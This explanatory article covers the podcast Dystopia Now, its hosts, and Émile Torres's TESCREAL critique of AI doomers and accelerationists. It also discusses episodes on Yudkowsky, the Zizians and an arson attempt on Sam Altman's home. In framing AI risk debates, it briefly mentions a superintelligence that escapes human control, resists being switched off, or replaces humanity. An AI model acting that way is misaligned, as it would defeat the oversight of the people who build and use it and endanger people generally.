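# Dystopia Now: Émile P. Torres and Kate Willett's podcast on Silicon Valley ideology and AI doom

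## What is Dystopia Now, and who makes it?

*Dystopia Now* is a podcast about the beliefs of the people who run and fund the American technology industry. Its makers are Kate Willett, a stand-up comedian, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction. They released the first episode in February 2025 and were still releasing new ones in November 2026. In its one-sentence description, Willett and Torres (2025) promise to explore "the philosophies and religions of Silicon Valley and tech billionaires".

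That description doesn't mention AI, and the show covers more than AI. The fear that a future AI will kill everyone is a recurring theme, but it is one of many beliefs that the hosts find among California's very rich. Judging by the hosts' notes, about a third of the twenty episodes that Willett and Torres released from 7 November 2025 to 28 May 2026 are mainly about human-level AI, human extinction or the movements that worry about them. Others cover social media slang, the American blockade of Cuba and surveillance pricing (using personal data to charge customers different prices). The show also contains a good deal of left-wing American politics.

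The show began with politics. Its first episode, the 53-minute "Elon Musk Part 1", came out on 3 February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Musk was then running DOGE, Trump's new office for cutting the federal government. In their notes on Audible (2025), the hosts ask what on earth Musk is doing and give a half-serious answer: he is trying, or pretending to try, to win a robot battle ten billion years from now, when digital beings have replaced humanity. They explain the two ideas behind the joke, longtermism and transhumanism, and how these "may be influencing" Musk's conduct in government. In these notes, the hosts do not claim to know whether Musk believes any of it.

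The journalist Tom Midlane later asked Torres why they had started the podcast. "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!" Torres answered, then withdrew the line as too grandiose (Midlane, 2025, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*). Torres's more sober reason was that most of the world's many bizarre ideologies have too little influence to be worth anyone's time, but this one has reached the top of the American government. Torres's examples were Musk at DOGE and Vice President JD Vance, who has ties to the investor Peter Thiel.

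### The vocabulary

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and is pronounced "tess-cree-all", according to Torres's article for general readers, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, credits the term on its *TESCREAL* page to the pair's academic paper, which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024.

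Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human species, such as ageing, a fixed set of senses and perhaps the body itself. A posthuman is a being so altered or so new that it no longer counts as human in today's sense. Extropianism was the first organised movement of modern transhumanists. Its members were libertarians who wanted to build advanced technology as fast as possible, and Torres told Midlane that their official reading list included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon and that event, the singularity, to be a turning point in history.

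Cosmism is harder to define. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay critical of the acronym, treats cosmism as a near-synonym for extropianism, but Torres separates the two. In Torres's account, an older cosmism dates from the late nineteenth century and is concerned with space colonies and bodily resurrection, while the modern kind, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel champions, adds to transhumanism the ambition to spread beyond the solar system and re-engineer the whole universe.

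The last three ideologies in the acronym matter most for arguments about AI risk. Rationalism here means the community, partly online and partly in the San Francisco Bay Area, that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. Its members try to make better decisions and hold more accurate beliefs. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and it is a major funder of AI safety work. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

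Torres distinguishes moderate longtermism, which treats the far future as *a* key priority, from radical longtermism, which treats it as *the* key priority. Both start from the argument that if our descendants survive for a very long time and settle other worlds, future people will vastly outnumber those alive now. By this reasoning, someone who wants to help as many people as possible should think mostly about future people.

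Each of the seven had its own name and followers before 2023. The acronym adds the claim that they form one bundle.

A few more terms come up in nearly every discussion of the show. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. An AI doomer thinks that advanced AI is likely to kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Willett and Torres use the word mockingly, but others often use it as a neutral label. An accelerationist wants people to develop AI as fast as they can, and the organised movement for this is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The hosts were discussing the dispute between doomers and accelerationists by their third episode, on 19 February 2025.

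### The hosts

Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", trained in philosophy and neuroscience and received a doctorate from Leibniz University Hannover in 2023. Their biography at Data & Society, a research institute they are affiliated with, lists their subjects as the ethics of emerging technologies and human extinction. The latest of their four books, *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation* (2024), has the same title as their doctoral thesis and traces how people have thought about what could cause human extinction and whether it would be wrong. Torres has also published in philosophy journals, including *Synthese* and *Bioethics*, and writes regularly for the magazine *Truthdig*.

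Torres used to promote longtermism. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, they describe a social media post from a few days before Christmas 2019, in which they warned that longtermism would bring catastrophe if it became widely accepted. The post startled their followers, because nearly all of Torres's research over "roughly a decade" had gone into promoting it. That puts the start at about 2009, although the figure is approximate and comes from Torres alone. Torres also told Midlane that they were a longtermist before anyone had coined the word.

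Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks* lists three of Torres's roles from those years: writer for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology; affiliate of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies; and research assistant to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, on the book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Torres also spent three or four months at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They told Midlane that their time there weakened their faith and left them with the sense that something was wrong.

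So Torres knows the movement from the inside, unlike most of its critics. But the *Asterisk* essay draws on the same history to call the subject a personal issue for Torres.

Torres also writes a newsletter, *Realtime Techpocalypse*, which the hosts introduced as new in the summer of 2025. The newsletter directory Reletter lists it as free and published about twice a week. It shares a good deal of material with the podcast. The notes for six of the twenty episodes from November 2025 to May 2026 link to one of its articles, usually on the episode's topic.

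Willett came to the show from comedy. Her debut album, *Glass Gutter*, came out in 2017, and Jesse Thorn listed it among the podcast network Maximum Fun's recent favourites in *Bullseye with Jesse Thorn* (2021). She made her network television debut on *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*, and Netflix released her fifteen-minute set in 2018 as part of *The Comedy Lineup*. She has also written jokes for *Beavis and Butt-Head*, according to *Kate Willett*, a short biography from the podcast company Earwolf. Her hour-long special *Loopholes* was new in April 2024, when The Comedy Bureau praised its frankness about sex and relationships in *TCB Debriefing 4/20-4/25/24* (2024).

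She had also worked in audio before. *Dirtbag Anthropology*, which Willett (2021) wrote and performed for Audible, is a series about modern masculinity featuring the comedian Margaret Cho and the pastor Nadia Bolz-Weber. She also co-hosted *Reply Guys*, a political comedy podcast more similar to *Dystopia Now*. Omnipop's *Kate Willett* calls it the first leftist political podcast with female hosts, a promotional claim that would be hard to check. These credits are in comedy and politics, and Torres brings the academic knowledge of Silicon Valley's ideologies.

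Both hosts want the show to be funny. Their first guest, the journalist Gil Duran, argued for this in *Dystopia Now*, a piece on The Nerd Reich, where he covers the politics of tech billionaires. He wrote that the material was dark but they had enjoyed themselves, and that humour has traditionally been a great weapon against authoritarianism.

### Format, funding and output

In most episodes, Willett and Torres either explain a person, a company or an idea themselves or interview a guest, most often a journalist or an academic with a new book. Of the twenty episodes from November 2025 to May 2026, eleven have guests. Larger subjects get a series, with two parts each on Musk and Jeffrey Epstein and three on the Zizians, a violent offshoot of the rationalist community.

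Willett and Torres occasionally answer questions from paying listeners. They devoted an April 2025 episode to these questions, which ranged from Torres's departure from longtermism to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

A normal episode lasts about an hour. Excluding one short preview, the episodes in that run of twenty are between 40 and 80 minutes long, with a median of 59. The earliest episodes were often shorter, and the second and third were under 40 minutes.

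The notes to many episodes include a reading list, but the lists vary widely. For an episode on Mark Zuckerberg and billionaires' bunkers, Willett and Torres supplied more than twenty links, sorted under headings, mostly to newspapers and magazines. For the second Epstein episode, the entry was "TBA". The first list lets listeners check factual claims, such as those about a land purchase in Hawaii. Such lists are less helpful for philosophical claims, for which the hosts tend to refer listeners to Torres's own articles.

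The podcast's money comes from Patreon, where audiences pay creators directly. In the summer of 2025 the hosts described themselves as "entirely listener supported" and said the money paid for editing. Paying members can join a chat and hear members-only episodes, which the hosts were offering weekly in August 2025. The show's notes don't include membership or income figures.

The free feed mixes complete episodes, the opening parts of longer conversations whose remainder is for Patreon members, and short previews of members' episodes. *PATREON PREVIEW: Listener Q and A* (2025) runs just under 13 minutes, and a May 2026 preview on surveillance pricing runs 11. When the hosts take a week off, they may unlock an old members' episode. They did this with the first part of the Zizians series but kept the other two parts behind the paywall.

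The free feed held 45 items in early December 2025, 53 by March 2026, and 62 by 28 May. These figures match the dated episode list exactly, but they include previews and unlocked episodes, so the number of complete free episodes is lower. They also leave out members-only material, so the hosts have recorded more than the count suggests.

The hosts often write "this week" in their notes, and for most of 2025 they did publish about weekly, with 45 items in the ten months to 4 December. The pace then slowed to about one every ten days, with gaps of up to nineteen days, apart from a weekly run between 23 April and 28 May 2026. A June episode covered "Pope Leo's Anti-AI Encyclical". The pace slowed again in the autumn, with episodes on 6 October, 16 October and 12 November. The November episode, still the newest a week later, was an interview with the activist Holly Elmore, who directs Pause AI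 US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI.

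## Why does the show put AI doomers and accelerationists in one camp?

Doomers tend to want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, while accelerationists want it as soon as possible. Willett and Torres put them in one camp because, in the hosts' account, both groups come out of one movement and hope for the same distant future, in which digital or heavily altered beings fill the universe. Ordinary people may have no place in that future, whichever side gets its way.

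The hosts make this argument in several episodes. "Elon Part 2: Doomers vs. Accelerationists" (19 February 2025) introduces the two camps. Audible's notes mention effective accelerationism, the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and what Google's co-founder Larry Page "really believes". In "TESCREAL Overview" (15 May 2025), the hosts and the comedians Kath Barbadoro and Alex Ptak went through the acronym letter by letter, discussing who invented each ideology, who believes it and what effect it has now (Dystopia Now, 2025). The episode's reading list includes Torres and Gebru's *First Monday* paper. "Four Companies, Under AGI" (26 January 2026) is about Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "The Ethics of Human Extinction Part 1" (20 March 2026) is about Torres's academic specialty and its influence on Silicon Valley (Dystopia Now, 2026).

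These notes list subjects more than conclusions. Torres has written out the full reasoning, most recently in newsletter posts from September to November 2026. The argument is therefore Torres's, and Willett may not accept every step.

### The family tree

*AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) describes a problem that early transhumanists faced. They wanted to re-engineer humanity and settle the universe, which required very powerful technologies: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, a category that included superintelligence. But anything that powerful could also kill everyone, through malice or by accident.

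In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in *Wired* that researchers give up whole fields of dangerous technology. Torres writes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky found this unacceptable because they needed the technology for the future they wanted. In Torres's account, the field of AI safety began when they set out to learn how to build it safely instead. Superintelligence became their main concern because it seemed to be both the best route to that future and the greatest threat to it.

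Torres (2026) says in *The Media Is Failing Us* that every major company racing to build superintelligence came directly out of the TESCREAL movement, and that the founders were pursuing a utopia rather than profit, which became an important motive only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. This is one answer to the question Willett and Torres raise in their notes to "Four Companies" of why the richest technology companies are so focused on AGI when all companies want profit.

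The claim that doomers and accelerationists share an origin is the least disputed part of the argument. The speakers in *The AI Doomers*, an episode of another podcast, also agree with it, and one says that very few people have told the story well. Ozy Brennan, who wrote the *Asterisk* essay against the acronym, accepts that the term is useful for pointing out the philosophy behind many conversations in Silicon Valley.

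The claim about the companies is harder to accept in full. Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and both have ordinary commercial reasons to invest in AI. A founder's beliefs are also weak evidence of what later employees believe. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

### The goal

A movement with one origin can have many aims, so Torres also claims that the people in the bundle want the same thing, a "cosmic posthuman utopia". People would use superintelligence to create posthumans or to become posthuman themselves. The posthumans would then build Dyson swarms, vast arrays of solar collectors around stars, to power planet-sized computers where trillions of digital people would live in virtual worlds.

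The evidence comes partly from Torres's memory of what they believed during their decade in the movement. That is useful testimony about the movement's philosophers, but it ends in 2019, three years before ChatGPT brought many new people and a lot of new money into AI.

The rest of the evidence comes from public statements, some stronger than others. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader", meaning humanity. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. The post fits Torres's account well, although Musk doesn't say in it what should happen to humanity afterwards.

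Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive superintelligence. He also signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve customers' brains so they can be digitised later. Torres (2026) cites both facts in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* as signs that Altman wants to become posthuman.

Torres's case is weaker for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In the November post, Torres says Amodei wrote that superintelligence will let us radically modify our biology and even upload our minds within three to eight years. But in the sentences Torres had quoted from Amodei's essay a month earlier, Amodei writes only that there "is a chance" of radically modifying human biology, and that uploaded minds "might someday" help humanity transcend its physical limits. These sentences show that Amodei takes the idea seriously, but not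 that it is Anthropic's purpose.

Torres often describes the goal as a heaven that atheists plan to build for themselves. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

Brennan's more serious objection is that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Transhumanists also differ over politics. The sociologist James Hughes, whose book *Citizen Cyborg* is on the hosts' reading list for a June 2025 episode, is a left-wing transhumanist. He and Eli Sennesh have defended left-wing transhumanism against Torres and Gebru's critique.

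### The arithmetic of future people

If the future could hold trillions of people, protecting it might seem to matter more than anything else. Torres calls the bundle dangerous mainly because of what this reasoning could justify. Brennan mentions one argument Torres criticizes, Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh the certain deaths of many people alive now.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such an argument works. Suppose 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and a donor can fund only one of two projects. A rescue project will certainly save a million people alive today, while a research project will lower the chance of extinction by one in a million.

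If the donor counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the research project saves 8,000 lives on average (8 billion multiplied by one in a million), and the rescue project is 125 times better. But if the donor also counts future people, the research project gains 100 million lives on average (100 trillion multiplied by one in a million). That makes it about a hundred times better than the rescue, so the donor funds the research and lets a million people die.

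The result depends on the size of the future population and the reduction in risk, which nobody can measure. With 100 trillion future people, the research project comes out ahead if it lowers the risk by more than about one in 100 million. If the future population is a hundred times larger, a reduction of about one in 10 billion is enough. Someone who expects a large enough future population can therefore justify almost any sacrifice with a guess about a very small probability. Torres also objects to the ranking of losses behind this calculation. In a passage Brennan quotes, Torres writes that for longtermists the worst part of an AI apocalypse would be the "nonbirth" of future people, not the deaths of 8 billion living ones.

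Brennan replies that longtermists rarely act on calculations like this one. Their philosophers generally regard such results as paradoxes and look for ways to avoid them. Large funders in effective altruism, such as Open Philanthropy, divide their money between causes that mainly help people now and causes that mainly help people later. Other people also care about future generations, including anyone who accepts higher fuel prices to limit climate change a century from now. But Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's stranger conclusions, and that the danger comes from this.

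For AI, the calculation matters less than Torres suggests. As Brennan points out, people who fear AI generally think the danger is large and near. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the people alive today. A donor could prefer it to the rescue project without giving any weight to future people. So a person can reject longtermism entirely and still be an AI doomer, if they think the risk is high enough.

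### What the two sides disagree about

Torres argues that doomers and accelerationists both think a future full of superintelligence would be good, but disagree about whether anyone can control it. Yudkowsky and Andreessen are a useful test of this claim because they hold nearly opposite views on AI policy.

As Brennan describes their positions, Yudkowsky believes that with present knowledge nobody can build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, and he wants to pause AI research indefinitely. Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history and blames those who would delay it for the deaths of hungry people and sick children it could have saved. Brennan says both men still assume that human minds are not special, that the world will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the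 stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

This comparison, made by a critic, supports Torres. Still, the acronym fits Yudkowsky better than Andreessen. The R in TESCREAL refers to Yudkowsky's rationalist community, and Torres quotes him on the "glorious transhumanist future" that safe superintelligence would bring. Effective accelerationism has no letter of its own, so Andreessen's connection to the bundle is looser and rests on the assumptions he shares with the others.

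There is also evidence that some people who worry about AI would refuse to give it up for good. In October 2026, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander published an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that superintelligence would want to kill everyone. Alexander wanted scientists to have the time and resources to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people want, and he wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would leave us in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres reads this as confirmation that such people would consider never building superintelligence a catastrophe in itself. That is a fair reading of Alexander, but other doomers may think differently. Holly Elmore, for example, leads a campaign for a pause and appeared on the show as what Willett and Torres call a "TESCREAL whistleblower".

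The two camps still disagree significantly about control, even though they share a goal. A government that followed Yudkowsky would shut down AI research, while one that followed Andreessen would leave companies free to develop AI as fast as they can.

Torres's own policy position makes the grouping more awkward, because Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky both think companies should not build superintelligence now, while Andreessen thinks they should. Yudkowsky agrees with Andreessen only about what to do once someone has learned to control it. Torres considers that agreement more revealing, but a legislator voting on a pause has more reason to care about whether companies should build superintelligence now.

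### Why "aligned" AI would not be safe either

AI companies warn that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Torres's last and most unusual step is to argue that an aligned one would probably end our species too, if its makers aligned it with the TESCREAL worldview.

Torres calls the view behind this pro-extinctionism and divides it into two steps. The first is to create posthumans or become posthuman, and the second is to let the posthumans replace humanity. Someone who accepts only the first step holds what Torres calls the coexistence view, while accepting both is the replacement view.

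People who hold the replacement view disagree about who the successors should be. AI successionists want to hand the world to machines with no ancestral connection to us. Others want the successors to be altered people who have uploaded their minds and perhaps merged with the superintelligence. Torres thinks journalists who write only about the successionists miss this second group, which Torres believes includes Yudkowsky and many others who reject successionism.

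Torres considers the coexistence view sincere but unrealistic. Once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would be useless to its economy, science and politics, but would still use land, energy and materials that the posthumans could use for other purposes. Torres sees no reason why the posthumans would keep us for long.

This prediction is open to doubt. People protect many animals and old buildings that have no practical use, because they care about them. Posthumans might care about humans in the same way, especially if their designers had set out to make them care. Torres's reasoning is also close to the doomers' own. Both conclude that humans would not survive alongside far more powerful beings that had other uses for our resources. If Torres is right, the doomers' fear of a misaligned superintelligence is reasonable too.

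Another difficulty is that the word "pro-extinctionist" suggests a person wants humanity to end. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never publicly say he wants this, and applies the label partly because of where they expect his plans to lead. Yudkowsky has come closer to saying it. Torres quotes him asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways", and takes this as a hint that there may be ethical reasons to get rid of us. But a person could ask that question without wanting anyone to die.

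Torres also argues from definitions. In Torres's account, Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for any event that would prevent the posthuman utopia, and alignment means making sure that superintelligence causes no existential catastrophe. By these definitions, an aligned superintelligence brings about the utopia, and any other kind is misaligned.

The conclusion depends on the first definition. Brennan defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of a greatly curtailed future, such as a dystopia like *1984*. By that definition, an AI that cured diseases and left our species as it is would not obviously be a catastrophe. Brennan also uses "misaligned" in a narrower sense, for a powerful AI that doesn't do what its makers want and resists being switched off. An engineer can work on that problem without any opinion about posthumans. Torres limits the argument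 to AI safety "as traditionally conceived", so it doesn't have to cover such engineers.

Hardly anyone has agreed to the utopia, and this simpler objection doesn't require any prediction about extinction. Torres writes that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligence or any other posthumans to take over, though the figure is rhetorical, since it is just the world's population. Even if the posthumans treated us kindly, a small group would have made an irreversible choice for everyone else.

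### Torres's new definition

Torres restated the meaning of TESCREAL in a post on 15 September 2026, writing that it is "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview", and reproduced the post in the newsletter. A 5 October version, included in Torres's post on successionism, calls this worldview "dominant" and "orthodox". In Torres's account, the seven ideologies explain where the worldview came from, and a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts it.

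This answers some of the objections. People can belong to the camp without believing in all seven ideologies, or even having heard of them, just as most people who believe in liberal democracy have never read its philosophers. Disagreements within the camp no longer count against the grouping either, and Torres expects more of them as people argue in public about which kind of posthuman should replace us.

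The new definition also narrows what Torres can claim. An effective altruist who fears AI but has no interest in a posthuman future is no longer a TESCREAList, and a left-wing transhumanist such as Hughes may not be one either. Torres therefore has to show what each person believes rather than infer it from that person's movement. "Dominant" is a claim about numbers or influence. Quotations from a few company heads are evidence of influence, since these people decide what their companies build, but they are poor evidence of what most people in the industry think.

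### Does the shared origin matter to the risk?

The history of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Even if Yudkowsky began studying the dangers of AI because he wanted a transhumanist future, a superintelligence could still escape human control. How likely that is depends on how AI systems behave and how well their makers can control them. Brennan similarly argues that, whatever their philosophy, people who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry more about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change.

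The shared origin matters to how much weight the doomers' agreement deserves. If a hundred people learned an argument from the same few writers, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it alone. The origin may also affect which solutions the doomers will consider. People who need superintelligence for the future they want have a reason to reject a permanent ban on it, even if they think the risk is high.

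In 2021 Torres wrote that if advanced technology kept developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe was "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and that technology was much more likely to cause our extinction than to save us from it. Their solution was to slow or completely stop innovation. Brennan, who quotes the passage, objects that this would require far greater sacrifices than anything longtermists propose. For most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and now 96% do. Brennan allows that Torres may have meant only unusually dangerous technologies, and says Bostrom proposed this more moderate idea first.

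The 2021 passage is about advanced technology in general. In an interview with the AMA Journal of Ethics (2025) about their article on existential health care ethics, Torres discussed human extinction as a whole and said many scholars would call its probability this century unprecedented. Torres's recent writing on superintelligence is mostly about what would happen if its makers succeeded. Torres considers extinction the likely result of an AI aligned with the TESCREAL worldview, so solving the doomers' technical problem would not remove the danger that worries Torres most.

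## What happens in the main episodes, and who are the guests?

The hosts' main episode on AI doom is *Fan Fic at the End of the World* (Willett and Torres, 2025), released on 1 November 2025. They spend an hour on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done more than almost anyone to spread the idea of AI doom, and introduce him as an "AI Doomer, Rationalist, and Harry Potter fan fiction author". In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die.

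That description is accurate. Yudkowsky wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel in which Harry tries to work out the laws of magic by experiment, and it brought many readers into the rationalist community. The joke depends on the order, because mentioning the fan fiction after "AI Doomer" makes the doom sound like another story he made up. The episode's title suggests the same thing. Willett and Torres had already mocked the novel in April 2025, when they billed it in *Q & A Part 1* as "the worst book I've ever heard of".

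Torres (2025) had made a more serious case against Yudkowsky two weeks before the episode, going through his failed predictions in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. In 1996 Yudkowsky announced that computers would overtake human intelligence in 2021, and soon changed the date to 2025. He expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. In the early 2000s he thought his own team would build a superintelligence towards the end of that decade.

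This is a bad record, although Yudkowsky was still a teenager in 1996. It is a good reason to ignore any date he gives. It matters less to the book's main claim, which is about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence, whenever that is.

Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern for safety. "Hiding" is a strong word, since Yudkowsky has described his transhumanist hopes in public for decades, though someone who knows him only from the book might miss them. The episode's reading list includes his long interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, where listeners can find his side.

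### The Zizians

The hosts' longest treatment of AI doom is their three-part series on the Zizians, made between May and August 2025. The group took its name from its leader, who called herself Ziz. In their notes, Willett and Torres describe it as a fringe group that began by fixating on AI doom and ended up justifying several killings in the name of a greater good.

The first part, "A Cult Within a Cult", is about where the group's ideas came from. The hosts discuss MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches rationalist techniques in workshops. They also discuss two oddities of rationalist culture, Roko's basilisk and doom circles. Roko's basilisk is a 2010 thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it was possible and didn't help build it. In a doom circle, people take turns hearing from the others what is most likely to ruin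 them.

In the second part, the hosts pick up the story after the group's protest against MIRI and CFAR and continue to Ziz's faked death and the first attack on Curtis Lind, a California landlord. They also cover three ideas about how to make decisions. An expected value calculation multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, as the donor in the earlier example did when choosing between a rescue and research on extinction. Pascal's mugging shows how this can go wrong. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward tomorrow. You don't believe the promise, but if the reward is large enough, even a minuscule chance that it is real gives handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it.

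The third idea is Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons as they do, and for anyone accurately predicting them. It can then seem rational to resist every threat, whatever the consequences, because nobody gains by threatening a person who never gives in. Violence doesn't follow from the theory, though someone could use this reasoning to excuse it. Yudkowsky also named Pascal's mugging, which he meant as a problem for people who reason like this.

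The final part is about the killing of an American Border Patrol agent, which made the group national news.

The series is useful evidence about how a small group can go wrong. In their notes, the hosts point to Bay Area housing costs and the human potential movement, a Californian tradition of intensive self-discovery, as well as to ideas. The series is much weaker evidence about AI doomers in general, because thousands of people have read the same essays without hurting anyone, and the Zizians had turned against MIRI and CFAR before the first attack on Lind. The title "A Cult Within a Cult" also presupposes that rationalism is a cult, which a series about its most violent offshoot cannot show.

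In the notes, the hosts say the Zizians combined utilitarianism (the view that the right action is the one with the best overall results) with "extreme accelerationist ideology". The accelerationist label is confusing because people who fear that AI will kill everyone don't usually want companies to build it faster, and the hosts don't explain what they mean.

### Kaczynski and the attack on Sam Altman

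Well before the podcast began, Torres warned in the Truthdig essay that people who believed an AI apocalypse was close might seriously harm others, and that some had entertained the idea of assassinating AI researchers. They wrote the essay soon after Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*. The hosts returned to the subject of violence twice in 2026.

"The Unabomber" (5 February 2026) is a 74-minute episode about Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician whose homemade bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. Willett and Torres call his beliefs a "brand of tech doomerism". Their only recommended reading is Torres's newsletter article on Yudkowsky and the Unabomber.

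The comparison between Kaczynski and Yudkowsky has some merit. Kaczynski worried that people would hand more and more decisions to machines until they could no longer switch them off, and Bill Joy quoted him on this at length in the *Wired* essay that alarmed the early transhumanists. But Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society, while Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology until people can build it safely, and hopes for a very high-tech future afterwards. Torres's own 2021 proposal to slow or stop innovation, like Kaczynski's aim, was about technology in general. We can therefore tell little from a person's view of technology about whether they would hurt anyone for it.

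"Altman Attack: What is Violence?" followed on 7 May, a few weeks after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The hosts suggest that Altman's own talk of AI killing everyone may be driving people who believe him to extremes. They also discuss the violence they see in his plans for the future. The reading list includes "The Merge", Altman's 2017 essay about humans joining with machines.

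The public facts about the suspect only partly fit this explanation. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, he was reportedly carrying kerosene and a list of the home addresses of AI executives and investors, and he told security staff that he meant to burn down their building and kill anyone inside. No court had yet tested these allegations. The Spectator reports that he was active on the public chat server of the activist network PauseAI, where a moderator warned him after he wrote in December 2025 that it was "time to actually act". He also recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to his Instagram followers.

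So he seems to have been listening to Yudkowsky's side at least as much as to Altman. Torres's 2023 warning fits the case better than the explanation in the episode's notes. Still, Altman may have made the doomers more convincing, because a warning about a product is easier to believe when the head of the company making it has said something similar.

The hosts' wider question is harder to answer. If "violence" includes plans that could kill many people or take away their livelihoods, then a company can be violent without physically attacking anyone. This definition draws attention to large-scale harm, but makes it harder to explain what is especially wrong with throwing a firebomb.

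Blaming violence on rhetoric is also risky for the show, because its hosts could be blamed in the same way. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that four days before the suspect allegedly threatened to burn down the building, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Willett and Torres have given sympathetic coverage to people who oppose data centres, but it would be unfair to blame them for the shooting, and the same caution applies to blaming Yudkowsky and Altman.

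### Effective altruism, from shrimp to the Vatican

The hosts are sometimes kinder to effective altruism. On 17 October 2025, they and Josh Gondelman, a comedian and former writer for *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver*, discussed the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that tries to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp. *The Daily Show* had already made fun of the charity. Willett and Torres promise laughs and "some serious reflection" on which beings deserve moral concern.

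The case for the charity is that people farm shrimp in enormous numbers and can cheaply make their deaths less painful. If there is a reasonable chance that shrimp feel pain, the money may prevent a great deal of it. This resembles the reasoning about future people that Torres considers so dangerous, since both multiply a very large number by an uncertain one. That resemblance alone is not a good reason to reject the charity, because the shrimp exist now, the chance that they suffer need not be tiny, and nobody has to die to help them. The hosts' reading list is harsher than their description, and includes an article by Torres whose title calls effective altruism a "welter" of fraud, lies, exploitation and eugenic fantasies.

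"Escaping Effective Altruism" (14 November 2025) is more personal. Over 64 minutes, the hosts discuss how Torres got involved in the movement and what first alarmed them about it, as well as the changing politics of Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir. They suggest reading Torres's *Aeon* essay against longtermism and a page about the meme of Karp waving a sword.

Other episodes are about the movement's influence on politics and the press. On 27 March 2025, Willett and Torres linked effective altruism to the "abundance" movement, which wants governments to make it easier to build homes and infrastructure. They also linked effective altruism to believers in race science who, they said, mixed in the same circles. In August, they and the blogger Rachel Adjogah discussed *Vox*'s Future Perfect section and *The Argument*, a new publication partly funded by Open Philanthropy. They complained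 that reporters close to effective altruism end up reporting on themselves.

The complaint about reporters is the stronger of the two, because readers can look up who funds a publication and judge its articles with that in mind. Sharing a social circle with a racist is poor evidence of a person's own views, and it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

In "Pope Leo's Anti-AI Encyclical" (11 June 2026), the hosts discuss the merits and faults of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. They also discuss the Vatican's decision to present it alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which they describe as the company that brands itself as most concerned with "AI Safety". The title of Torres's accompanying article begins "Shame on the Pope, Shame on EA".

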